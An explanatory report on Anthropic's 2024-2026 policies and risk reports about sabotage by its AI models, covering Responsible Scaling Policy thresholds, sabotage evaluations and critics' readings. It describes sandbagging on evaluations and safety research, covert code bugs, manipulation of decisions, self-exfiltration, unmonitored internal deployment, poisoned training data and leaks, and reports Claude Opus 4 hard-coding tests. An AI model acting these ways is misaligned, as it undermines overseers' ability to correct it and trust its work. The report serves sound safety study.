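# Anthropic's commitments on sabotage by its AI models: what they covered in 2024 and 2025, and how critics read them

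## Where Anthropic wrote about sabotage

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops and sells the Claude family of AI models. In 2024 and 2025 it wrote several times about the risk that one of these models might commit sabotage, meaning, roughly, that the model might of its own accord undermine the oversight, research or decisions it has a part in. The company never issued a single policy on the subject. Its promises, tests and conclusions sit in separate documents, which it wrote for different purposes:

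- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, and two revisions: version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from 31 March 2025, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from 14 May 2025
- a research paper on testing models for sabotage, which the company released on 18 October 2024 with a summary for general readers, Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024)
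- the system card that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025
- a pilot sabotage risk report from Anthropic (2025), which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on 28 October 2025

At the end of 2025, Anthropic added two smaller items: a promise made with a product launch and a framework that a California law required it to publish.

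### The basic terms

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's public account of the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and Anthropic (2023) issued the first such policy on 19 September 2023. Other developers followed voluntarily, and by December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with comparable documents.

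Anthropic's RSP of 2024 and 2025 sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which the existing safeguards stop being enough. The company tests each markedly stronger model against these thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs better protection. If Anthropic cannot show that a model falls well short of a threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic groups the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. ASL-2 is the baseline, with security that should stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 has to hold up against persistent attempts at misuse and against most would-be thieves, though not against a state that specifically targets the company. A model requires ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate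 science degree make and use a biological weapon.

The threshold that matters for sabotage is Anthropic's AI research threshold, AI R&D-4. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic must then move to a higher ASL and produce an affirmative case, a written argument about the risks from misaligned models and how it has reduced them.

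Misalignment means that a model acts on goals or habits its developer did not intend. It includes much that Anthropic does not count as sabotage, such as flattering the user. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one can. It is a particular problem for an RSP, which depends on tests that measure what a model can do. If a model failed such a test on purpose, it would be rated below the threshold, and the developer would not apply the stronger safeguards.

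The remaining documents are system cards and risk reports. A system card is a long technical document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, the safety tests and the developer's assessment of the risks. A risk report is Anthropic's name for a document that states how much risk exists. Bowman and colleagues chose the term over "safety case" because that might have implied that the company had met a level of safety set in advance, which they were not claiming.

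### What Anthropic promised, and what it only reported

Only some of this material consists of commitments, meaning promises that outsiders may hold Anthropic to. It also includes research results, which are findings about some models under some conditions, and descriptions of practice, which record what the company did last time and may or may not do again.

The promises are mostly in the RSP, which is binding only in a limited sense, because Anthropic calls it "our voluntary safety policy" and can amend it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the policy describes as an external body. Anthropic has to publish the new text before it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. These rules make changes visible but do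 little to make them difficult. Anthropic also committed to commissioning an outside review about once a year, which would check whether it had followed its own procedures but not whether the results were good.

The paper of October 2024 is research. It came out three days after version 2.0 of the RSP, which makes the two look like parts of one announcement, but it obliges nobody to do anything. The company's Alignment Science team built four tests of whether a model could

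- steer a person towards a bad decision without arousing suspicion,
- slip bugs into code,
- hide a dangerous ability during testing,
- skew its reports when set to oversee another model.

The team tried these tests on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and judged that "minimal mitigations" were enough for models at the time. Anthropic wrote that it expected developers to use such tests in future, well before releasing a model. Because this was a forecast about good practice, a reader could not fairly accuse the company of breaking it.

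Anthropic's ASL-2 safeguards include publishing a system card for each significant new model, so it had committed to publishing one for Claude Opus 4, but not to including much of what the card contains. In the abstract, Anthropic described its safety tests as in line with its RSP commitments, then added that it was including "for the first time" a detailed alignment assessment, which searched for many kinds of misaligned behaviour. The material on sabotage is in this added part. One section covers sandbagging, and another, about a page long, is titled "Subtle sabotage capabilities". The testers also looked for "a willingness to sabotage our safeguards", in a passage that Belshaw quoted in *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, a blog post about the card. Anthropic therefore tested for sabotage before releasing the model, but as a matter of practice rather than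 to meet a commitment.

Claude Opus 4 had not reached the AI research threshold, so the RSP did not yet require an affirmative case, and Anthropic described the pilot report as "not currently load-bearing" under the policy. Bowman and colleagues wrote it to find out what such a case would involve before the company needed one. They gave drafts for criticism to Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to attack the company's own safety arguments, and to METR, which is independent of Anthropic but originated the RSP idea. An outside reader wrote in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, on the forum LessWrong, that the report's reassuring conclusion was unsurprising but that the precedent was a big deal, because no developer had made anything so close to a safety case for a model before.

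Anthropic soon turned this precedent into a commitment. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It restated the commitment on its RSP page in February 2026. The commitment was not in the text of the RSP, and it applied whether or not a model had reached the AI research threshold.

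The last document of the period was written to meet a legal requirement. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which came into force on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic set out its plan on 19 December 2025, the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its announcement listed "AI sabotage and loss of control" among the risks the framework covers, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could not simply decide to withdraw the framework, although the law leaves developers considerable freedom over which safety measures to adopt.

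### The word "sabotage" in the RSP

Given how often Anthropic used the word elsewhere, it is surprising how nearly absent it is from the policy itself.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not address sabotage directly. It mentions that an AI system might try "to subvert the goals of its operators", but only as an example of a future risk for which Anthropic might refine the framework. For models that reached the AI research threshold, the company wrote only that it expected to require a strong affirmative case about the risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals". It put off the details until its models could handle software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

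Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, does not contain the word "sabotage" either, but it makes the duty firmer by changing "we expect" to "we will develop". Anthropic probably first took on an obligation that covers sabotage in this version, not in the better-known rewrite of October 2024.

Version 2.2 states the duty in the same words, and "sabotage" appears once, in the last sentence of the changelog. Anthropic was narrowing its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that process them. It justified this partly by saying that the danger at the AI research threshold generally lies in "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than in theft. The reasoning is coherent, since protecting weights from theft by staff does little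 about a model already operating inside the company. But Anthropic's only use of the word in its main safety policy was to explain why it would require less security, and the same revision added no safeguard against sabotage.

The absence of the word "sabotage" from the RSP makes little difference to the scope of the duty. A model that undermines its overseers to serve its own aims is pursuing misaligned goals, and the changelog shows that Anthropic had this case in mind. Bowman and colleagues treated the difference between the RSP's language and their own as slight, and offered the pilot as roughly the affirmative case that the policy describes. The two terms may not cover exactly the same cases, since "misaligned goals" refers to a model's aims and "sabotage" to its behavior. The omission matters more to anyone trying to hold Anthropic to account, because the RSP contains no "sabotage commitment"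 to keep or break. It contains only the requirement for an affirmative case, which applies only when a model reaches a threshold, and Anthropic itself determines whether that has happened.

### A company that sells what it warns about

Anthropic makes its money from the models these documents describe, through its own chat product, direct access for other businesses, and partners. It competes with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others to build the most capable models, and says that this serves safety. In each of the three RSP versions, the company wrote that it wanted to demonstrate "that it is possible to balance innovation with safety", and to set a standard that other developers would adopt and regulators might learn from. Such a demonstration can persuade rivals only if Anthropic stays competitive. Commercial considerations also appear in the policy itself. Where several interim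 safeguards would satisfy the safety criteria equally well, Anthropic undertook to pick whichever changed the customer's experience least. It also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. It removed some commercially sensitive passages from the public version of the pilot report, though both review teams saw them. None of this is evidence that Anthropic decided a safety question on commercial grounds.

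In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, it still promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate. Such a halt could be very expensive for a company in this market. Anthropic has acknowledged this pressure. When it welcomed the California law, it argued that legal force would keep such commitments from being "abandoned quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies".

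### Two readings

Anthropic interprets its own documents as setting out a duty that grows with a model's capability. Models that can do little harm need only light safeguards, and an affirmative case is required once a model could do a researcher's job and so has real opportunities for sabotage. The pilot report fits this account well, since Anthropic did the work and invited criticism of it before its policy required either.

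Critics see a promise that Anthropic can reword when it becomes hard to keep. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* already made this charge when Claude Opus 4 was released, arguing that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest pledges. The changelogs and the complete rewrite of the RSP in February 2026 give this reading some support.

The documents of 2024 and 2025 cannot show whether Anthropic intended to keep or amend its promise to produce an affirmative case. Anthropic determined that none of its models reached the AI research threshold in those years, so it never had to produce one. Until it has to, a company with either intention can behave in exactly the same way.

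## What Anthropic meant by sabotage

Anthropic defined sabotage twice in this period. In the research paper of October 2024 it described an ability that a model might have, and in the pilot report of October 2025 it described a risk. The risk depends on the model's ability, but also on whether the model is inclined to act, whether anyone would stop it and how much harm would follow.

### 2024: an ability

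The paper starts from the possibility that capable models could "subvert human oversight and decision-making in important contexts". In its main example, drawn from Anthropic's own line of work, a model that helps to develop AI might covertly interfere with tests of its dangerous abilities, with the monitoring of its behaviour or with decisions about its release. The researchers called such abilities "sabotage capabilities". They also had other large organisations in mind, and in one test the model tried to mislead people making fictional business decisions.

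Sabotage in this sense has to be secret, so a model that openly wrecked a project would not have demonstrated the ability. In the coding test, for instance, a model succeeded only if it planted several consequential bugs that survived for two simulated weeks and did not look suspicious enough to prompt a closer inspection.

Anthropic's definition of sabotage does not include motive. The researchers instructed or trained their models to commit sabotage and then measured how well they did. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show what the model would do unasked. They also measured the ability against particular safeguards, because they hoped to show that a model could not succeed while "operating under a given set of mitigations". By that standard, the same model could count as capable of sabotage at one company but not at another with stronger safeguards.

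### 2025: a risk

The pilot report concerns "sabotage risk", Anthropic's shorthand for the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". An act counts only if it goes against what the developer intended, the model began it on its own, and it adds substantially to the chance of a later catastrophe.

A model that could sabotage its developer but had no tendency to do so would look alarming in the 2024 tests and still pose little sabotage risk. The difference between ability and tendency had become important by 2025. Bowman (2025), the pilot report's lead author, explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody was monitoring them or trying to stop them. Anthropic could therefore no longer offer much reassurance by arguing only that its models were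 incapable of sabotage, at least for simple forms of it.

The newer definition drops the requirement of secrecy, so an act can count whether or not the model hides it. One of the acts Anthropic went on to list, publishing the company's documents on the open internet, is highly visible. Concealment still affects whether a plan would work, because Anthropic expected that a handful of unmistakable attempts would lead it to withdraw the model from important uses or heavily modify it.

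The 2025 definition also excludes harm that stays small. A model that talked a manager into a poor business decision would have shown a sabotage capability in the 2024 sense, but in 2025 the same act would count only if it might lead to a catastrophe.

Two of the four abilities that the researchers tested in 2024 have clear successors in the 2025 report. Steering people towards bad decisions became the sabotage of government decisions, and slipping bugs into code recurs in several places. The other two, hiding a dangerous ability during a test and skewing reports on another model, have no entry of their own. The 2025 list of harms includes "sandbagging", but there the word means deliberately poor work on safety research. Anthropic treated the faking of test results mainly as a possible flaw in its evidence, and after each of its main claims about Claude Opus 4 it asked whether deception by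 the model could have distorted the evidence. This is defensible, since a model that fakes a test has not yet hurt anyone. But the main concern in the 2024 paper, that a model could corrupt its developer's judgement of that same model, moved from the list of harms to the discussion of method.

### What falls outside the definition

In the 2025 report, Anthropic left out harm in which people's own harmful intentions play "a central role". It also left out

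- sycophancy, meaning flattery or telling users what they want to hear
- the hard-coding of tests, where a model that should write a working program writes the expected answers into the code instead
- hallucination, where a model states things that are false or invented.

A footnote in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives two further examples of harms outside the report's scope: politically biased content and help for novices who want to make biological weapons.

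Anthropic left some problems out of its definition of sabotage for practical reasons. Bowman and colleagues described sabotage as a category of behaviour that poses "distinct emerging risks at high capability levels" and is hard to deal with unless a developer has prepared well ahead. They contrasted it with hallucination. Bowman said that sycophancy "very clearly involves misalignment", but that both it and the misuse of models to make weapons need different tests and remedies from sabotage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had mostly dealt with misuse until then. So when Anthropic leaves a problem out of the definition, it is assigning it to another team or document, without claiming that the problem is minor.

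The exclusion of hard-coded tests is the least clear-cut, because Anthropic did not count hard-coding as sabotage but did treat it as a possible cause of sabotage. A model rewarded in training for passing a check in a way its instructions forbid may learn more broadly to say one thing and do another. Anthropic thought that gaming the training signal like this, known as reward hacking, was likely to be among the subtlest sources of misalignment in models as capable as Opus 4. It had seen Opus 4 hard-code tests, but reported no sign that this had led to wider deception.

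Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is one possible result of sabotage. Anthropic expected any loss of control to come about through acts of sabotage, but called it a "somewhat narrower set of catastrophic outcomes" than the set it was considering. For example, if a model published Anthropic's technical secrets and a less careful developer used them, people might eventually cause a disaster by using their AI systems badly, without ever losing control of them. In practice the difference is small, and Bowman described the acts in the report as leading ultimately to "some severe loss of control type scenario".

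### The nine pathways

To make the definition concrete, Anthropic described nine pathways from an act of sabotage towards a catastrophe. It roughly rated each pathway on how often the model would have to act (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single act would be (complexity).

| Pathway | Harm | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Safety research slows down or reaches wrong conclusions because the model does poor work on many tasks | High | Low |
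| Targeted sabotage of safety research | A few important experiments or systems go wrong, and researchers build on the false results | Low | High |
| Code backdoors | Later misaligned models find weaknesses that help them compromise Anthropic's systems | Low | High |
| Poisoned training data | A successor model acquires a misaligned goal, which it pursues in certain circumstances | Moderate | Moderate |
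| Leaks that damage the developer | Anthropic loses its competitive advantage and, on its own assumption, some of its power to reduce risk | Low | Low |
| Self-exfiltration | A copy of a model runs outside the company, beyond monitoring and other safeguards | Low | High |
| Persistent unauthorised internal deployment | A copy of the model runs unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers and can assist other sabotage | Moderate | High |
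| Sabotage at other AI developers | Research at other companies that can train frontier models suffers similar damage | Varied | Varied |
| Sabotage of government decisions | Officials act on information that the model has slanted in its own interests | High | Moderate |

These ratings indicate which arguments Anthropic could use against each pathway, not how dangerous the pathway is. If a pathway requires frequent action, the model would have to pursue the same goal in many unconnected settings, and the company's alignment audit would be more likely to detect that goal. If a pathway requires difficult action, the model would have many chances to make a visible mistake. A leak requires neither frequent nor difficult action, so both arguments are weak against it. Anthropic called leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out and the one furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm.

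To undermine a safety project, a model would need to underperform repeatedly while keeping its failures close to the rate that people expect from its other work. To shift government policy, it would have to slant what it showed officials and their advisers at nearly every opportunity. Self-exfiltration would begin with a few highly suspicious acts, and Anthropic based its low frequency rating on this stage because it could most easily intervene then. Keeping the escaped copy running would take sustained effort near or beyond the limits of what Opus 4 could do. Anthropic put an unauthorised internal deployment in its own category only if it persisted, and treated one lasting less than a few days as targeted sabotage.

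METR accepted the list but objected that Anthropic had explained too little about the complexity ratings, especially those for targeted sabotage and poisoned training data. It classed this as a significant issue, its label for a disagreement that adds real uncertainty but doesn't overturn the conclusion. How hard it is to corrupt safety research at Anthropic depends on the company's precautions, and METR pointed out that if there were none, existing models might be capable of such sabotage. A rating of "high complexity" is therefore partly a judgement about those precautions. This resembles the 2024 approach of measuring ability against a given set of safeguards, but in 2024 the researchers specified them.

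The ratings seem to depend little on the model. A stronger model is more likely to succeed at a difficult act, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, keeps the 2025 ratings for the eight pathways it retains.

METR also had a smaller complaint about the two pathways that concern safety research. It thought Anthropic had focused on execution, such as how long an experiment takes and whether the code runs, and had paid too little attention to steering. A model that influences which questions a team pursues could set safety work back even if it did every task well. Anthropic did list the promotion of unpromising ideas among its examples of sandbagging, but METR was right about the emphasis. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it expected its monitoring to work less well when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results.

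### Why the pathways stop short of catastrophe

Anthropic called the nine pathways "intermediate unwanted outcomes", in which sabotage creates the conditions for a later catastrophe. None of them ends in mass deaths or anything comparable. Bowman described each as the "key first action" by the model. Anthropic found it more productive to focus on these outcomes because it expected nearly all the risk in question to arise through one of them, or through a similar one that the same defences would address. They are also easier to reason about, because a company can check who would notice a faked experiment and how quickly they would respond, while nobody can say much in detail about how a future AI catastrophe would unfold.

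This approach works only if the list is representative. Anthropic wrote that it did not think anyone deeply understood the full range of such risks, and it did not claim that the list was complete. But it claimed that a strong case against each of the nine risks listed would give fairly high assurance about sabotage in general. Bowman said the team had to keep revising the list before it felt reasonably confident of this. METR agreed with the claim and found no fault with the reasoning or information behind it.

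In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's report of August 2026, the blogger thezvi considered a later list of eight pathways plausible and useful but not sufficient. If a developer prepares for eight dangers it has named, its success against them is little evidence that it could handle one it did not foresee. The list would be a fair sample only if the developer had not planned for the items on it. This objection is strongest against defences built for one pathway and weaker where Anthropic relies on general facts about a model, such as Opus 4's unreliability on long tasks, which would also hinder an unforeseen plan.

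It is also hard to decide how large a contribution to a later catastrophe is "significant". In 2025 Anthropic set no figure, and its authors could not agree on a numerical estimate of the risk. In February 2026 Anthropic offered as a guide that it was prioritising sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a very large amount, for example by half or more of its previous level. If the chance of such a catastrophe were 2 per cent, an act of sabotage that raised it to 3 per cent would qualify. This shows the scale Anthropic had in mind, but it does not settle borderline cases, because nobody can measure the likelihood with or without the sabotage.

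### Why most of the concern is with use inside Anthropic

Seven of the nine pathways concern what a model does while working for Anthropic, because the company expected a substantial share of the catastrophic risk to come from its own use of the model. Its models are likely to get many of their most powerful tools and permissions inside the company first, and large amounts of computing power are easiest to reach there. Goals such as self-preservation, which are useful to a system whatever else it is pursuing, are most likely to become prominent where people decide whether to retrain or retire it. Sabotage inside the company could also do the most to change how AI develops.

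Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor the actions of AI agents on its systems and assess whether newly trained models are aligned. A misaligned model in these jobs would have opportunities for sabotage because it would be helping to both build and check its successor. The damage could carry over into later models, whereas a bad answer to a customer usually affects only that customer.

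Others now share this focus. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by the British government institute UK AISI, describes efforts to simulate models working inside AI companies. The stated concern is that misbehaviour in safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

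Apart from its own use of its models, Anthropic was more worried about governments than about rival developers, and thought governments accounted for a large majority of the remaining risk. It did not list a risk pathway for ordinary business customers. It admitted that it was less able to measure and manage what happens in their use of Claude, because they can connect it to any tools they like and may not tell the model or the company what the consequences could be. It said this was not a major reason for giving such uses lower priority. Still, "sabotage risk" in the 2025 report is best read as an estimate for a few powerful institutions, with the rest of the world covered mostly by inference.

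### Four cases

Suppose a user asks Claude to repair a program, and the model writes the expected test results into the code and says the program works. The model has deceived the user without being told to, but this is hard-coding mixed with flattery, and Anthropic excluded both from its definition of sabotage. The case is harder if the model is helping with Anthropic's safety research and invents data to give a researcher the result they plainly hope for. Reporting fake data is one of Anthropic's examples of sandbagging on safety research. Yet the company described that pathway as deliberately poor work on tasks where good work might lead to the model losing power, and a model that is trying to please has no such purpose. On a strict reading of the 2025 report, its motive puts the act outside the definition, although the false data harm the research just as much.

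Suppose Claude is working inside Anthropic, comes to believe that the company is concealing wrongdoing, and posts internal documents online. This counts as sabotage in the 2025 sense, even if many people would admire the model's motives. Anthropic discussed whistleblowing by models under that heading. It fits the 2024 sense poorly, because the model acts openly and does not corrupt anyone's oversight. The answer also depends on whose documents the model posts. Publishing one customer's private correspondence would be a serious failure, but it would be hard to connect to a catastrophe.

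If a criminal directed Claude to break into an AI developer's systems and leave a backdoor there, the damage could be identical to the damage in one of the nine pathways, but Anthropic would treat it as misuse because human intent is central to it. The 2024 definition distinguishes less clearly between misuse and harm that a model causes on its own, since the ability to plant bugs unnoticed is equally useful to a misaligned model and to a criminal who controls an obedient one. Mixed cases are possible under the 2025 wording too. If the criminal asked for something modest and the model then copied itself to an outside server unprompted, most of the harm would come from the model's own actions. This would probably fall within Anthropic's scope, which is limited to threats "caused largely by model actions", but someone would have to judge how much of the harm came from the model and how much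 from the criminal.

The last case is a model that quietly does worse on safety work than it could. If it does so on purpose and often, this is the plainest example of sabotage on the list, but the purpose is hard to establish. In February 2026 Anthropic noted that it did not directly train its models for performance on safety tasks, which is one innocent reason a model might do worse on them. It was also not confident that it could detect sandbagging just by looking for unusually bad results in particular areas of research. thezvi thought that people would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but that models also underperform through something like a lack of motivation, which is harder to catch. Such a model would have an unintended habit but no plan. Whether that is sabotage depends on how much deliberation the word "deliberately" requires, which the 2025 definition leaves unclear.

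### How Anthropic changed the definition in 2026

Two of these cases depend on the model's motive, the part of the definition that Anthropic kept revising. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 defined sabotage as a model with powerful access inside an organisation autonomously exploiting, manipulating or tampering with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. The model might do this "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals", and Anthropic expressly mentioned innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The definition would now cover the model that invents safety data to please a researcher and, it seems, one that merely gets the analysis wrong, if enough depends on it. Anthropic also removed leaks from its list of pathways, leaving eight.

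Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for the model Claude Mythos Preview, described the threat in much the same way but no longer called it "sabotage", and "targeted sabotage" of safety research became "targeted undermining". The threat now covered actions that go against Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave, or that are otherwise self-evidently undesirable, whether the model intended the extra risk or caused it as a side effect of a misaligned act. The definition again excluded "honest mistakes", as well as intentional misuse. This wording covers inventing data to please a researcher but not getting the analysis wrong, which is probably the most natural place to draw the line. Anthropic listed only six pathways this time and did not consider those that depend on outside use, because it had not released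 the model for general access.

In August 2026 Anthropic also defined misalignment. According to the text thezvi quotes, it is a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the constitution, and if it could plausibly influence what the model produces. Under this definition, reasoning can be misaligned without leaving a visible trace. The definition cannot be applied directly with existing tools, and Anthropic conceded that full understanding might require interpretability methods that do not yet exist.

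thezvi liked this definition but criticised Anthropic for building a threat model on it that leaves out sloppiness and incidental harm. The criticism about incidental harm is hard to square with thezvi's own summary of the report's terms, in which a computation can be harm-inducing whether or not the harm is intended. The criticism about sloppiness is stronger. thezvi relays an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which an AI system carelessly sets up other agents, or trains a new model, and the result is misaligned although the system that produced it was not. Anthropic would class the original carelessness as a failure of capability. But a model that trains its successor badly by mistake can leave the company with the same dangerous successor as one that does it on purpose.

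## The company's view: a duty that grows with what models can do

Anthropic did not require an affirmative case for weaker models. It argued that a model that makes frequent mistakes and can't work alone for long has little chance of corrupting a company's research, whatever goals it has picked up.

### Why wait for the ability

In each 2024 and 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic wrote that the handling of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

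Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls for "proportional protection", meaning that safeguards become stricter as the danger grows. Anthropic expected one strict safeguard, its ASL-3 security standard, to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security. People protecting a weak model can't use that time to protect a dangerous one, so a company that treated all its models as equally dangerous could end up less safe.

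"Iterative" reflects Anthropic's doubt that it could work out in advance which measures would suit models far beyond the existing ones, so it preferred to test its models regularly and adjust. Its first year under the RSP gives this some support. The 2023 policy called for tests every three months, and Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late while its staff improved their methods. Staff had also replaced some placeholder tasks named in the policy with ones they thought better, though it was unclear whether they could do so without amending the policy. The company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. It also lengthened the interval to six months, explaining in the changelog to version 2.0 that the shorter one had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That is a sensible reason for the change,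 though the three-day delay is a weak one. Outsiders have only the company's account of how the first year went.

"Exportable" means that other developers could adopt the same approach. In its 2024 reflections on the policy, Anthropic described its main goal as turning safety concepts into practical guidelines for fast-moving technical organisations. A rule so demanding that only one company followed it would have little effect on models built elsewhere.

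Another argument applies to sabotage in particular. Developers can measure what a model is able to do much better than what it is inclined to do. If a duty depends on ability, the company can find out whether the duty applies before anything has gone wrong.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave two reasons for tying the duty to AI research. A model that did much of this research could speed up progress until the company's ways of assessing risk no longer worked. The ability to do the research would also be an early sign of high autonomy, at which point misaligned AI could become a significant danger. But the company added that there was no "bright line" at which these threats became concerning. The threshold is therefore a practical choice about when to require a full argument, and a model just below it is not necessarily harmless. Leaking documents, for instance, takes much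 less skill than a researcher's job. Anthropic would presumably answer that leaks are also the furthest removed from a catastrophe.

### How a model reaches the threshold

Under the RSP as it stood in 2025, Anthropic began with a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. It counted as such if its effective compute had increased at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in method, so a fourfold increase means the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute. If neither condition applied, the company did not have to test further, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still ask for a full assessment.

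In a full assessment, which it hoped to finish within about a month, Anthropic had to

- map the most likely and most serious ways the model could contribute to harm, and show that it had not overlooked any substantial risk
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- try to bring those skills out, including in versions of the model without the safety training that might hide them
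- forecast informally whether further training or better techniques would improve the results before the next assessment.

To keep a model under its existing safeguards, Anthropic's staff had to write a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't make that argument, stricter safeguards applied. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon or another weapon of that class. It had not established that the model could do this, but released it with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. This is good evidence that the mechanism could impose a burden on the company, though those safeguards were aimed at misuse and theft, not sabotage.

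For AI research, Anthropic added an earlier checkpoint, the ability to complete without help a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic reasoned that a model that fell short of the checkpoint could not have reached the more demanding threshold, so showing that it fell short was enough. Anthropic promised that once a model reached the checkpoint, it would start testing for the threshold itself and publish an update on its progress. It also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by then. The checkpoint replaced a threshold in the 2023 policy for models able to replicate and adapt on their own, which would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered.

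Opus 4 had mixed results on the checkpoint tests. It solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard software problems, short of the pass mark of more than half. But in 15 of 46 attempts (33 per cent), it wrote a good enough program to find near-duplicate lines in a file. That was above the pass mark of 20 per cent, and Anthropic decided it could no longer use this test to rule out the ability.

Opus 4 mostly fell short on the tests for the threshold itself. In its best run, it made a piece of low-level code about 73 times faster, a record for that test, but it missed the target for the hardest version of the task. Anthropic also tested it on research exercises based on its own researchers' work, where any score below 0.6 was considered low enough to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 0.355, less than the 0.440 of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic suspected this was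 partly because it had tuned the instructions for the older model, so the test may have understated what Opus 4 could do, though the gap to 0.6 was large.

Anthropic also asked a few of its technical staff to try Opus 4 on their own research and engineering tasks for more than two hours. None of the four researchers whose answers Anthropic reported thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. The panel was very small and its members worked for the company, but they were judging almost exactly what the threshold describes, which no automated test did.

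### One threshold becomes two

In version 2.0, Anthropic had a single AI research threshold, which a model could reach by either automating an entry-level researcher's work or causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In version 2.1, Anthropic split this into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 for automation and AI R&D-5 for acceleration, each with its own safeguards. Version 2.2 kept this arrangement.

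| | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Security if a model automates the researcher's work | At least ASL-3, and Anthropic expected to need more | ASL-3 |
| Security if a model dramatically accelerates progress | At least ASL-3, and Anthropic especially expected to need protection against states | At least ASL-4, which protects against theft by states, and possibly more |
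| Affirmative case for automation | Anthropic expected to require a "strong" one | Anthropic "will develop" one, with stated contents |
| Affirmative case for acceleration | Anthropic expected to require a "strong" one | Anthropic expected to require one |

The company presented the split as a clarification of which abilities would require more than ASL-3. The duty to write an affirmative case became firmer, but Anthropic also stopped expecting to need stronger security for a model that could automate a junior researcher's work. It dropped some demanding language too. In version 2.0 it had asked for a strong case "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation", but it later removed both the word "strong" and the phrase about accountability. Critics have given such changes more weight than the company does.

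Oddly, the affirmative case was still only an expectation for AI R&D-5. This probably matters little, because a model that could transform the pace of AI research would almost certainly have passed AI R&D-4 already.

Anthropic defined the upper threshold with some arithmetic, which it had already included in version 2.0. It estimated how quickly the effective compute of the leading models had grown each year between 2018 and early 2024, by multiplying three factors:

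- 4.2 for growth in the computing power used for training
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for improvements made after the main training.

The product is about 35. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if the world's most capable model makes two years of progress at the previous rate in a single year, or if Anthropic projects that it will. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35 = 1,225, which the company rounded to about 1,000-fold.

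The threshold is approximate because Anthropic described the factor of 3 as an informal estimate, and squaring it magnifies any error. If the true factor were 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold. The figure is better understood as shorthand for "twice the usual speed" than as something the company could measure precisely.

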